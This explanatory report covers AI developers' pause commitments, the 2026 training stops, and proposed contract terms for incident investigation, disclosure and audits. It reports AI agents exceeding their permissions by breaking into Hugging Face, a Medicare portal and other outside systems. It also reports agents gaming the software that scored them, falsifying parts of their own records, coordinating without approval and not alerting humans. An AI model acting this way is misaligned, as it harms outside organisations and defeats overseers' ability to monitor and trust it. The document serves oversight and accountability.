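Anthropic had a reason for each change. For instance, fixed tests can miss new dangers, and the three-month limit had pushed its teams to test often rather than well. But the changes gave the company more discretion over the trigger, or reduced what it had to do to avoid a pause.

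Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic separated its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It moved the demand for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is low into the recommendations, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It replaced the pledge with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it said were "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions.

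Some duty to delay survives in an appendix about competitors, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, still includes. As written in version 3.0, it covers "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working test for these is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company will delay such a model in two situations:

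1. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It then waits until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It then waits until its own precautions are at least as good.

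Neither situation covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. A pause would probably matter most in such a race, but Anthropic has not promised to delay in one.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a danger threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The public could then get a misleading picture of the risk.

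Holden Karnofsky, who had defended if-then commitments in 2024 and later joined Anthropic, took significant responsibility for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He also conceded that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

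In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought the old text clearly read as unconditional, and argued that if the pledge had depended on other companies all along, Anthropic could have written that directly.

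The competition argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. By 2026 a pause would probably have hurt the company more, and it was less willing to accept that. A pledge to pause is meant for exactly this case, so critics can fairly say that it failed once keeping it became harder. In Anthropic's favour, it withdrew the promise openly and wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", which is much better than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it.

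The argument about incentives is stronger. A company that measures its own model and stands to lose a lot from a bad result will be tempted to find a good one. The company can reduce that temptation and still promise to stop, either by letting someone else do the measuring or by attaching a smaller first step to the threshold, such as a ten-day stop.

The amendment rule was the pledge's weakest part. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version only "prior to or on its effective date", so it doesn't have to give advance notice. It released version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Frequent changes aren't bad in themselves. Anthropic says it made two minor updates in April 2026 after readers noticed language that could be clearer.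 But canceling a promise to pause should require a stricter procedure than clarifying a sentence.

### Adjusting to rivals

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

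The two companies put the burden of proof in different places. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force unless it can show that a competitor has changed the situation. Anthropic may proceed unless it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that all the relevant competitors are careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and that uncertainty favours proceeding under its clause.

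OpenAI's wording is therefore safer, but it still lets OpenAI judge its own case. It also allows protections to weaken gradually, since a developer that stays slightly better than a careless competitor may still not be careful. A developer could fix both problems by asking an outside evaluator to confirm the facts about the competitor and naming a minimum level of protection to keep whatever anyone else does.

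### The stops of 2026

Developers did stop some of their work in 2026, and each time the developer made the decision itself.

| What stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Did an earlier promise require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, announced in August | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that the Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Arguably, but OpenAI did not say so |
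| OpenAI's training and internal use of its frontier models, in September | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Only in part |
| The release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI released a successor 50 days later | No published promise clearly did |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and some of its training, in the summer | Its models had broken into outside organisations during faulty tests | Several weeks | Probably not |

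The August case shows why the word "may" matters in a trigger. OpenAI's 2025 framework, like its predecessor, called for a halt if a model reached "critical", the level above "high", until the company had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Whether OpenAI had to stop or did so voluntarily depends on whether a possibility is enough to trigger the promise or a firm finding is needed. OpenAI did not present the pause as required by its framework.

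The August pause was also limited in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* said the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its agents had found no route to the internet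 that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI went further than its 30-minute rule, which could have required it to pause the run that reached the internet but not all the other training. It also chose the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. Testing the defences before resuming was a sensible condition, but it would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published it beforehand and let an outside evaluator confirm the result.

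*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the release as delayed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour. Exame reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

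An outsider can't tell how strict the standard was, or whether the successor met the same one. On the day OpenAI announced its decision, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. There it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it described full safety cases as something it was still working towards.

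Anthropic's halt is the least documented of the four. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anadolu Agency had reported in July that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Exame adds that Anthropic postponed a stage of pre-training, in which a model first learns patterns from large amounts of data, to strengthen security. The policy's appendix on competitors would not obviously have required any of these steps.

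These cases suggest that a developer will sometimes stop even while it has competitors. Both companies accepted delays, and OpenAI held back a finished product. But the stops of known length were short. The stops also came when people were watching, and OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A developer might not accept a six-month pause when fewer people are watching, so a clause would still be worth having.

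### How one estimate can undo a clause

Suppose a ten-day review of a training run would cost 10 units. A hidden fault would cost 500 if nobody caught it, and the review finds 60 percent of faults. If the chance of a fault is p, the review saves 0.6 × 500 × p on average, or 300p. Stopping pays if

300p > 10,

which means that p must be above about 3.3 percent.

The safety lead puts the chance at 5 percent, so she expects the review to save 15 units and cost 10. The head of product puts it at 2 percent and expects the review to save only 6. They agree about everything else, and both have done the sum correctly. Nobody has much data on faults in a new kind of model, so neither can prove the other wrong.

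Suppose the company has promised to pause "if it identifies a significant risk of serious harm". The safety lead thinks the promise applies, and the head of product sincerely thinks it doesn't. The computers run until someone decides to stop them, so they keep running while the two argue, and the clause fails without anyone breaking it.

The head of product and the safety lead may also be counting different losses. If a fault would cause losses of 500 but the company would bear only 100 of them, stopping is worthwhile for the company only when the chance of a fault is above 16.7 percent. The head of product could therefore accept the safety lead's estimate of 5 percent and still refuse to stop. A clause has to specify whose losses count as well as whose estimate to use.

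The two sides can avoid much of this dispute by agreeing on a test before the run starts. Suppose a model with a serious fault fails the test half the time, and a sound model fails it 5 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives each person's new estimate:

| Result | Safety lead, starting at 5% | Head of product, starting at 2% | Does stopping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails | 34% | 17% | Yes, for both |
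| The model passes | 2.7% | 1.1% | No, for both |

They still disagree about the numbers after the test, but they now agree about what to do. The stops would also lose well under 1 unit per run on average, because only 6 or 7 percent of runs would fail the test. The test's error rates are estimates too, and people can dispute them, but that dispute is easier to settle before anyone knows the model's result.

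A clause built on such a test might read:

> When a training run is half finished, the outside evaluator gives the model the agreed control test and sends the result to the developer and the safety committee at the same time. If the model fails, the on-duty engineer pauses the run and all internal use of its checkpoints within an hour. The developer gives the committee the records it requests within two days. The committee decides within ten days of the failure whether the run may resume. If it misses the deadline, the run stays paused and the deputy named in this agreement decides by the next day. The committee may allow the run to resume only after the developer has explained the failure and the model has passed a new version of the test. The developer may amend this clause with the committee's consent and 90 days' public notice. No amendment applies to a run that has already started.

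The run stays paused by default because, after a failed test, even the head of product would expect a review to save about 51 units, while each extra day of waiting loses about 1. If the test were much weaker, or delay much more harmful, the opposite default could be right.

The last sentence of the clause would have made the biggest difference to Anthropic's pledge. The company could still have changed its policy in February 2026, but not for a model already in training.

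### Promises that depend on other promises

Even a well-written clause doesn't resolve Anthropic's worry about stopping alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that the leading developers agree in advance on how capable a model could become before further progress required extra safety guarantees, according to Inc. Russia. The publication notes that the industry has no binding agreement.

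Developers could make their promises to pause conditional on each other's. But if two companies each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their promises forever without pausing. They need to make the duty to pause depend on the other's signature instead. In a pact with a minimum number of signatories, no company has to pause until enough have signed, and then all the signatories are bound at once.

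Suppose five developers consider a six-month pause that would cost each one 20 units in lost business. Each developer that pauses makes the world safer, which is worth 6 units to each of the five. A developer that pauses alone gets 6 − 20, or −14. If three pause, each of them gets −2. If four pause, each gets 4, and if all five do, each gets 10. If the promise takes effect only when at least four sign, a developer can sign knowing it won't have to pause alone or in a group too small to be worthwhile.

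With a minimum of four, the fifth company still does best by staying out, because it gets the safety benefit of the others' pause, worth 24, without pausing itself. Setting the minimum at five removes this incentive, since no one pauses or benefits if any company refuses. But it also gives every company a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, and it has never taken effect.

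The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after 55 countries had joined, including industrialised ones that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. AI developers could similarly require that the companies joining a pact account for a set share of the computing power used for the largest training runs, so that a few small companies couldn't bring it into force while the leaders stayed out. Because a pact among competitors to delay their products might break competition law, the developers would probably want a government's approval first.

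A minimum removes the fear of signing alone, but not the temptation to sign and cheat. In the example, a company that joins a pause of all five and secretly keeps training gets 24 instead of 10. Suppose the pact would collapse and nobody would gain anything if the others caught the cheating early. Cheating would then be worth 24 times the chance of escaping detection, so the company does better by keeping its promise only if the chance of getting caught is above about 58 percent.

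Outsiders can't easily see whether a company is training a model, though they can see whether it has released one. OpenAI restarted its training 22 days before it told the public. A competitor that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on OpenAI's announcements, would have paused about three weeks too long.

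## Keeping the agreement working through new models and incidents

Late news of a restart could mislead a competitor for three weeks, and the information in an evaluator's report can be older than that when the report is published. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered the AI agents that four developers were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR published it on 19 May, 64 days after that period ended.

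In June 2026 Anthropic estimated, in *When AI builds itself*, that the length of task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months, or about 1.4 over the 64 days before METR's report appeared and about 1.3 over a six-week pilot like Transluce's.

These factors measure capability, but risk also depends on monitoring and permissions. If a developer's monitoring improves faster than its models, it may be safer at the end of a pilot than at the start. Giving an old model new permissions may immediately make the developer less safe.

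Evidence about what models can't do goes out of date quickly. METR concluded that the developers' agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them highly robust against security measures. It expected the second conclusion to weaken substantially within months. Less than eight weeks after the report came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

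METR's next exercise ran from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. By the start of August, task length would have grown about 2.2 times since the first assessment ended. A reassuring conclusion should therefore expire, for example after four months or when a more capable internal model arrives, whichever comes first. A finding of weakness can remain valid for longer, because a flaw remains until somebody repairs it.

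### Improvised access after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for ways to fool the software that would score them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

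On 28 July, METR proposed a plan for such cases. Developers would log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. According to The Decoder, one central question was how an agent's motives had arisen from its training. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI the next evening for a planned two days. OpenAI had agreed to let them study the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, but the question about training was out of scope.

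| Visit | Records the investigators had | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then some 200 more. The full set of messages came late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts | The main kinds of message, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, covering nearly all the agents involved | The order of events, and who had worked on what |

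The investigators themselves discovered that their set of transcripts was incomplete. During the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity. With the final set of transcripts, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them.

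The extra records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records, which they found in about 7 percent of transcripts, always on a small scale. They also learned that a label they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. A report based on the planned two days would have contained at least one of these mistakes.

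OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back twice, making researchers available during a hectic month, and raising the limits on the investigators' computer use tenfold. But the investigators were not entitled to any of this. They received the nearly complete records 33 days after the period under study, and their report came out 11 days later. Fear of losing future invitations also affected their drafting.

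Some evidence may have been lost before the investigators arrived. By 19 July, agents had gained enough control over the system holding the agents' messages to alter or delete them, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had made significant changes or deletions but couldn't rule it out. The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, which was sensible containment but meant the investigators couldn't test it.

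The investigators also had to rely on a model involved in the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol had run about 5 percent of the attacking agents, and it also ran the AI agents that did most of the analysis, which used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR noticed no lies from the agents doing the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed them. A future agreement could require that the analysis use a model that had no part in the incident, running on the developer's premises so that the transcripts don't reach a competitor.

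### Finding an incident and reporting it

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. In each, the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open, and Claude broke into real systems. In the most serious case, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

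In August, Anthropic's staff found a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed while they were assembling transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

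The first scan had relied on AI agents, partly because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. Gathering records for an outsider made Anthropic's staff check which records existed, so METR's investigation was useful before METR had read any transcripts. A single case can't show that outside reviews usually have this effect, and Anthropic might have found the fourth incident eventually anyway.

OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack also found that, on 18 June, an agent researching medical spending had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Its security team had documented the access by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but OpenAI first told the Australian government on 10 September.

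OpenAI took at most 55 days to notice the access and at least 29 more to report it. It said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The explanation is believable, but the operators didn't need a complete account to take the portal offline.

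The government was slow as well. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach four days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. He also wanted to know why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

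Anthropic took more than six months to find its January incident, much longer than OpenAI took to find the Australian one, so it would be too simple to treat Anthropic as the good example and OpenAI as the bad one. A contract can't set a deadline for noticing an incident, but it can require regular searches, let an evaluator check a random sample of what those searches covered, and set a deadline for telling the people affected.

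OpenAI had documented the Australian access three days before the investigators' last visit. But it was outside their scope because it took place eight days before the period they had agreed to study, even though it too involved an agent entering an external system without permission. An incident agreement should cover similar events that the developer discovers during the investigation, whatever their date.

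### Terms for incidents

The parties should agree on evaluators' access before an incident. The contract can name the on-call evaluators, the kinds of records they may read, and the redaction rules, so that an incident gives them access without new negotiations. With such terms in the Hugging Face case, the evaluators could have started on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack, instead of eight days later.

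The contract also has to define an incident. OpenAI's 16 September framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour has a usable definition, which covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems, whether or not they cause harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether a case needs further investigation (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). An evaluator that sees such an event should also be able to start the process, because otherwise the developer can delay it by arguing about the definition.

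Within an hour of the first credible sign of an incident, the developer should copy the transcripts, system logs and exact times to storage that neither the agents nor the test's managers can alter. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence (METR's *Updates*). The developer should also keep a sealed copy of the model, so that investigators can later test it under secure conditions if the safety committee allows it.

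Notice deadlines should also run from that first sign. The developer could have 24 hours to tell the evaluator, the safety committee and any outside organisation affected. It would phone a named security contact where one exists, and call the national cybersecurity agency if nobody replied within four hours. The first notice may be incomplete as long as the developer marks it as incomplete.

OpenAI's framework gives the company six business days to tell the public about cases that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Meeting these deadlines would be a big improvement. The cases OpenAI published with the framework included ones it had discovered on 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, going by the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so the public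 had waited between 38 and 114 days to learn of them.

But complex cases can take longer, particularly those that involve third parties. It makes sense not to publicize a flaw in someone else's website until its owner has fixed it. The owner needs to know at once, though, so a longer deadline for public disclosure should come with a short deadline for telling the owner.

The organisation affected by an incident may have its own reasons to keep it quiet. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Such a veto could hide an incident indefinitely. A fixed 14-day delay, which the national cybersecurity agency could extend once if the flaw were still unfixed, would protect the organisation nearly as well.

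Evaluators owe developers notice in return, because their own tests can go wrong. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Evaluators should have the same 24 hours to give notice as developers.

Somebody also needs authority to act before the full committee can meet. The committee's on-call member could decide which related work may continue, with the decision lapsing after 72 hours unless the committee confirms it. The evaluator needs less power, because it doesn't run the systems and may misjudge what is safe to switch off. It should be able to insist that the developer preserve records, and to say publicly if the developer refuses.

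### Terms for new models and renewal

Instead of naming particular models, a contract could cover "the most capable models in internal use", as METR's exercise with the four developers did. The developer would also give ten working days' notice of three events:

- A new model is about to enter internal use.
- A training run will use more than twice the computing power of any run the evaluators have covered.
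- A model is about to receive much broader permissions, such as access to the systems that train its successor.

By default, the evaluators' existing rights would extend to the new model or run, and the two sides could then negotiate changes. But access doesn't give evaluators more time, so one with six people may have to drop an old question to take up a new one, or decline the new model altogether. It should say so publicly within the ten days, because otherwise readers will assume somebody is checking.

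An agreement can also expire while an incident is still being investigated. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it by mutual agreement. It gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. It would be better to give METR a right to that time, since a developer can gain by answering questions slowly when a deadline is near. If an investigation is open, the agreement should stay in force until the evaluator has published its report.

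For ordinary renewals, the old terms can continue until both sides sign new ones. The contract could require both sides to publish their disagreements if they haven't signed after six months, to keep outdated terms from lasting for years.

### What standing access costs

Each permanent account adds credentials that attackers could steal. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a similar breach would put more at risk if the evaluator had standing access.

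Most of this risk comes from accounts that are open when nobody needs them. If a developer has six incidents a year and each investigation takes ten days, accounts that open only for incidents would be open for 60 days instead of 365. If the chance of theft is proportional to that time, it would fall by about five sixths. The accounts should also give access only to the preserved copies, so that investigators can't disturb engineers who are still trying to contain the agents.

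Someone has to open the accounts, and if the developer holds the only key, the parties will have to negotiate again over opening them. A trustee could hold a second key and use it four hours after the first sign of an incident, unless the developer has given a referee a specific security reason to wait.

The risk of rushed findings is harder to remove. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims, and that wanting to disclose quickly had limited its early analysis.

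Publishing the early report was better than waiting for the longer study. It correctly described three break-ins and let other developers check their own tests for the same fault. It was wrong about why Claude had acted as it did and, as the fourth incident showed, about how many cases there were. Developers should therefore have short deadlines for reporting what happened, when, and to whom, but can take weeks to explain why. When they give an early count, they should state which records they have searched.

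### An invented incident, hour by hour

At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, agents running on Model K are testing software for a developer. The developer's contract with its embedded evaluators, led by Omar, ends at midnight on Thursday. Ruth is the safety committee's on-call member.

| Hour | What happens | Who owes what to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A monitor reports that an agent has opened files on a university library's server | The on-duty engineer stops the agent and owes the incident lead a call within 15 minutes |
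| 1 | The lead can't yet tell whether the library had agreed to a test | The lead owes the trustee a sealed copy of the records and the model, even if this proves to be a false alarm |
| 2 | The lead phones Omar and Ruth | Each owes the lead a reply within an hour. If Ruth doesn't answer, her deputy takes over |
| 4 | The evaluators' accounts open | The developer owes them the preserved records. They owe the developer a log of every file they open |
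| 6 | Ruth suspends Model K's tests that use a network and lets other work continue | She owes the managers written reasons, and the committee a handover by hour 72 |
| 8 | The lead phones the library, which had agreed to nothing, and leaves a message | The developer owes the library the time of the access, a list of the files, and advice on closing the gap |
| 12 | Nobody has called back | The developer owes the national cybersecurity agency a call |
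| 14 | The agency reaches the library's director, who takes the server offline | The library owes the developer nothing. The developer owes it a named engineer until the repair is complete |
| 24 | The lead sends a preliminary notice | The developer owes Omar and the committee the known facts, the open questions and a list of the records searched |
| 30 | Omar's team checks random entries in the full index and finds that the search left out a second computer cluster | The developer owes the team those records within 12 hours |
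| 41 | The new records show that another agent entered a museum's server on Sunday | The developer owes the museum a call by hour 65 |
| 70 | The contract reaches its end date | Both sides still owe each other everything in it, because the investigation is open |
| 72 | Ruth's authority lapses, and the full committee meets | Omar owes the committee a short note on which facts his team has confirmed. The committee owes the managers a decision on the suspended tests |

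Omar doesn't explain in his note why the agents did it. Two of his colleagues think Model K misread its instructions, and a third thinks the model ignored them, so they ask the committee for permission to test the sealed copy.

The developer plans to begin training Model L the following Monday, with three times the computing power it used for Model K. It gave notice of the run two weeks ago, so the evaluators' rights already cover it. Omar has only four people, so he can't watch the new run while he investigates the old one. He tells the developer and the committee on Friday morning, and posts on his organisation's website that nobody outside the company is examining Model L yet.

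## Checking performance and making breach costly

The company's managers can read Omar's website too. Until he finds more staff, they could break a promise about Model L with little risk that an evaluator would notice. Even a severe penalty might not stop them, because they would hardly expect to face it.

A penalty deters a breach only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If q is the chance of detection, P the penalty and g the gain, the condition is

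q × P > g.

Suppose a developer gains 10 by breaking a promise. To deter the breach, the penalty has to exceed 50 if overseers detect one breach in five, but only 20 if they detect half. Better checking can therefore replace harsher punishment, which is useful because nobody can currently impose very harsh punishments on AI developers.

Several weak checks can together be as effective as one strong check. If an evaluator, an employee and an automated search each have an independent 20 percent chance of detecting a breach, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. But if all three rely on the same records, a manager can hide the breach from all of them by altering those records.

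Once a breach is noticed, somebody still has to prove it and act on it. If overseers notice half of all breaches but an official wins a case over only 40 percent of those, a breach has only a 20 percent chance of being penalized. Delay weakens the penalty further. A developer that gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the one before will treat a fine of 50 due in four years as if it were a fine of about 33 today.

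Courts often make a company hand back what it gained from a breach. This can't deter a breach on its own, because a company that gains 10 keeps it if the breach goes undetected and merely breaks even if it is caught. Deterrence would require a further penalty of more than 40 if the chance of detection is 20 percent, or more than 10 if it is 50 percent.

### What outsiders can check from public documents

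The easiest check is to compare a company's promises with what it has published. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. They searched company documents published up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and gave a point only where a document showed that the company had done what the indicator required.

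The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17 percent there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its defences against theft. Some of the companies barely develop models of their own, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. A company that secretly broke a promise could also still score well, because Wang and colleagues didn't use leaks or press reports.

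The scores are therefore a better measure of what companies disclosed than of what they did. But they also show that the original deal lacked a way to monitor whether companies kept it. Wang and colleagues suggest that, after six months, signatories publish a report on what they have done about each commitment. For the White House Accord of September 2026, that report would be due by the end of March 2027.

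A promise can also be too vague for anyone to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company could have scored 54 percent just by combining the best existing practices from all twelve.

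This study graded the written promises, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Its most useful finding is that most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

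If a company has promised only to "consider" a pause, even an evaluator with complete access to its records will almost never catch it in a breach. Vague wording pushes q in the formula towards zero, however much access the evaluator has.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Public documents can't settle most questions about a developer's conduct, so the next step is an audit with access to private information. Audits differ greatly in reliability, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far they can rely on each one.

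At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors get more private information, take less on trust, and assess risks across the whole company. The paper recommends that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the leading ones soon move up to AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

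The label would help readers a good deal, since "independently audited" could now mean anything from a week with a company's slides to months with its records. It would also show which kind of breach an audit might catch. An auditor who relies on the company's statements will find honest mistakes far more often than lies. If an audit catches 60 percent of accidental failures but only 10 percent of deliberate ones, and the company would gain 10 from either carelessness or lying, a penalty of 17 is enough to make it take care, but deterring it from lying requires a penalty of more than 100.

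Auditors can also be careless or dishonest. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A small nonprofit auditor couldn't pay a large fine, so losing accreditation is a more realistic threat.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

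METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. These reviews are the best public example of a check whose findings can be unfavorable to the developer.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR agreed in May but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In summarising the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

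METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic could have reported only the agreement.

Anthropic sent METR its planned changes, and METR expected the public report to follow them. The changes did not fully satisfy METR, whose updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still judged the support inadequate. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report. Reviewing both versions lets readers see what the developer corrected and what it left unchanged.

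By August, Anthropic had also changed its rules. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new threshold for automated AI research, along with changes to redactions and to how the company reviews its risk reports. METR's criticism may have contributed to these changes, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

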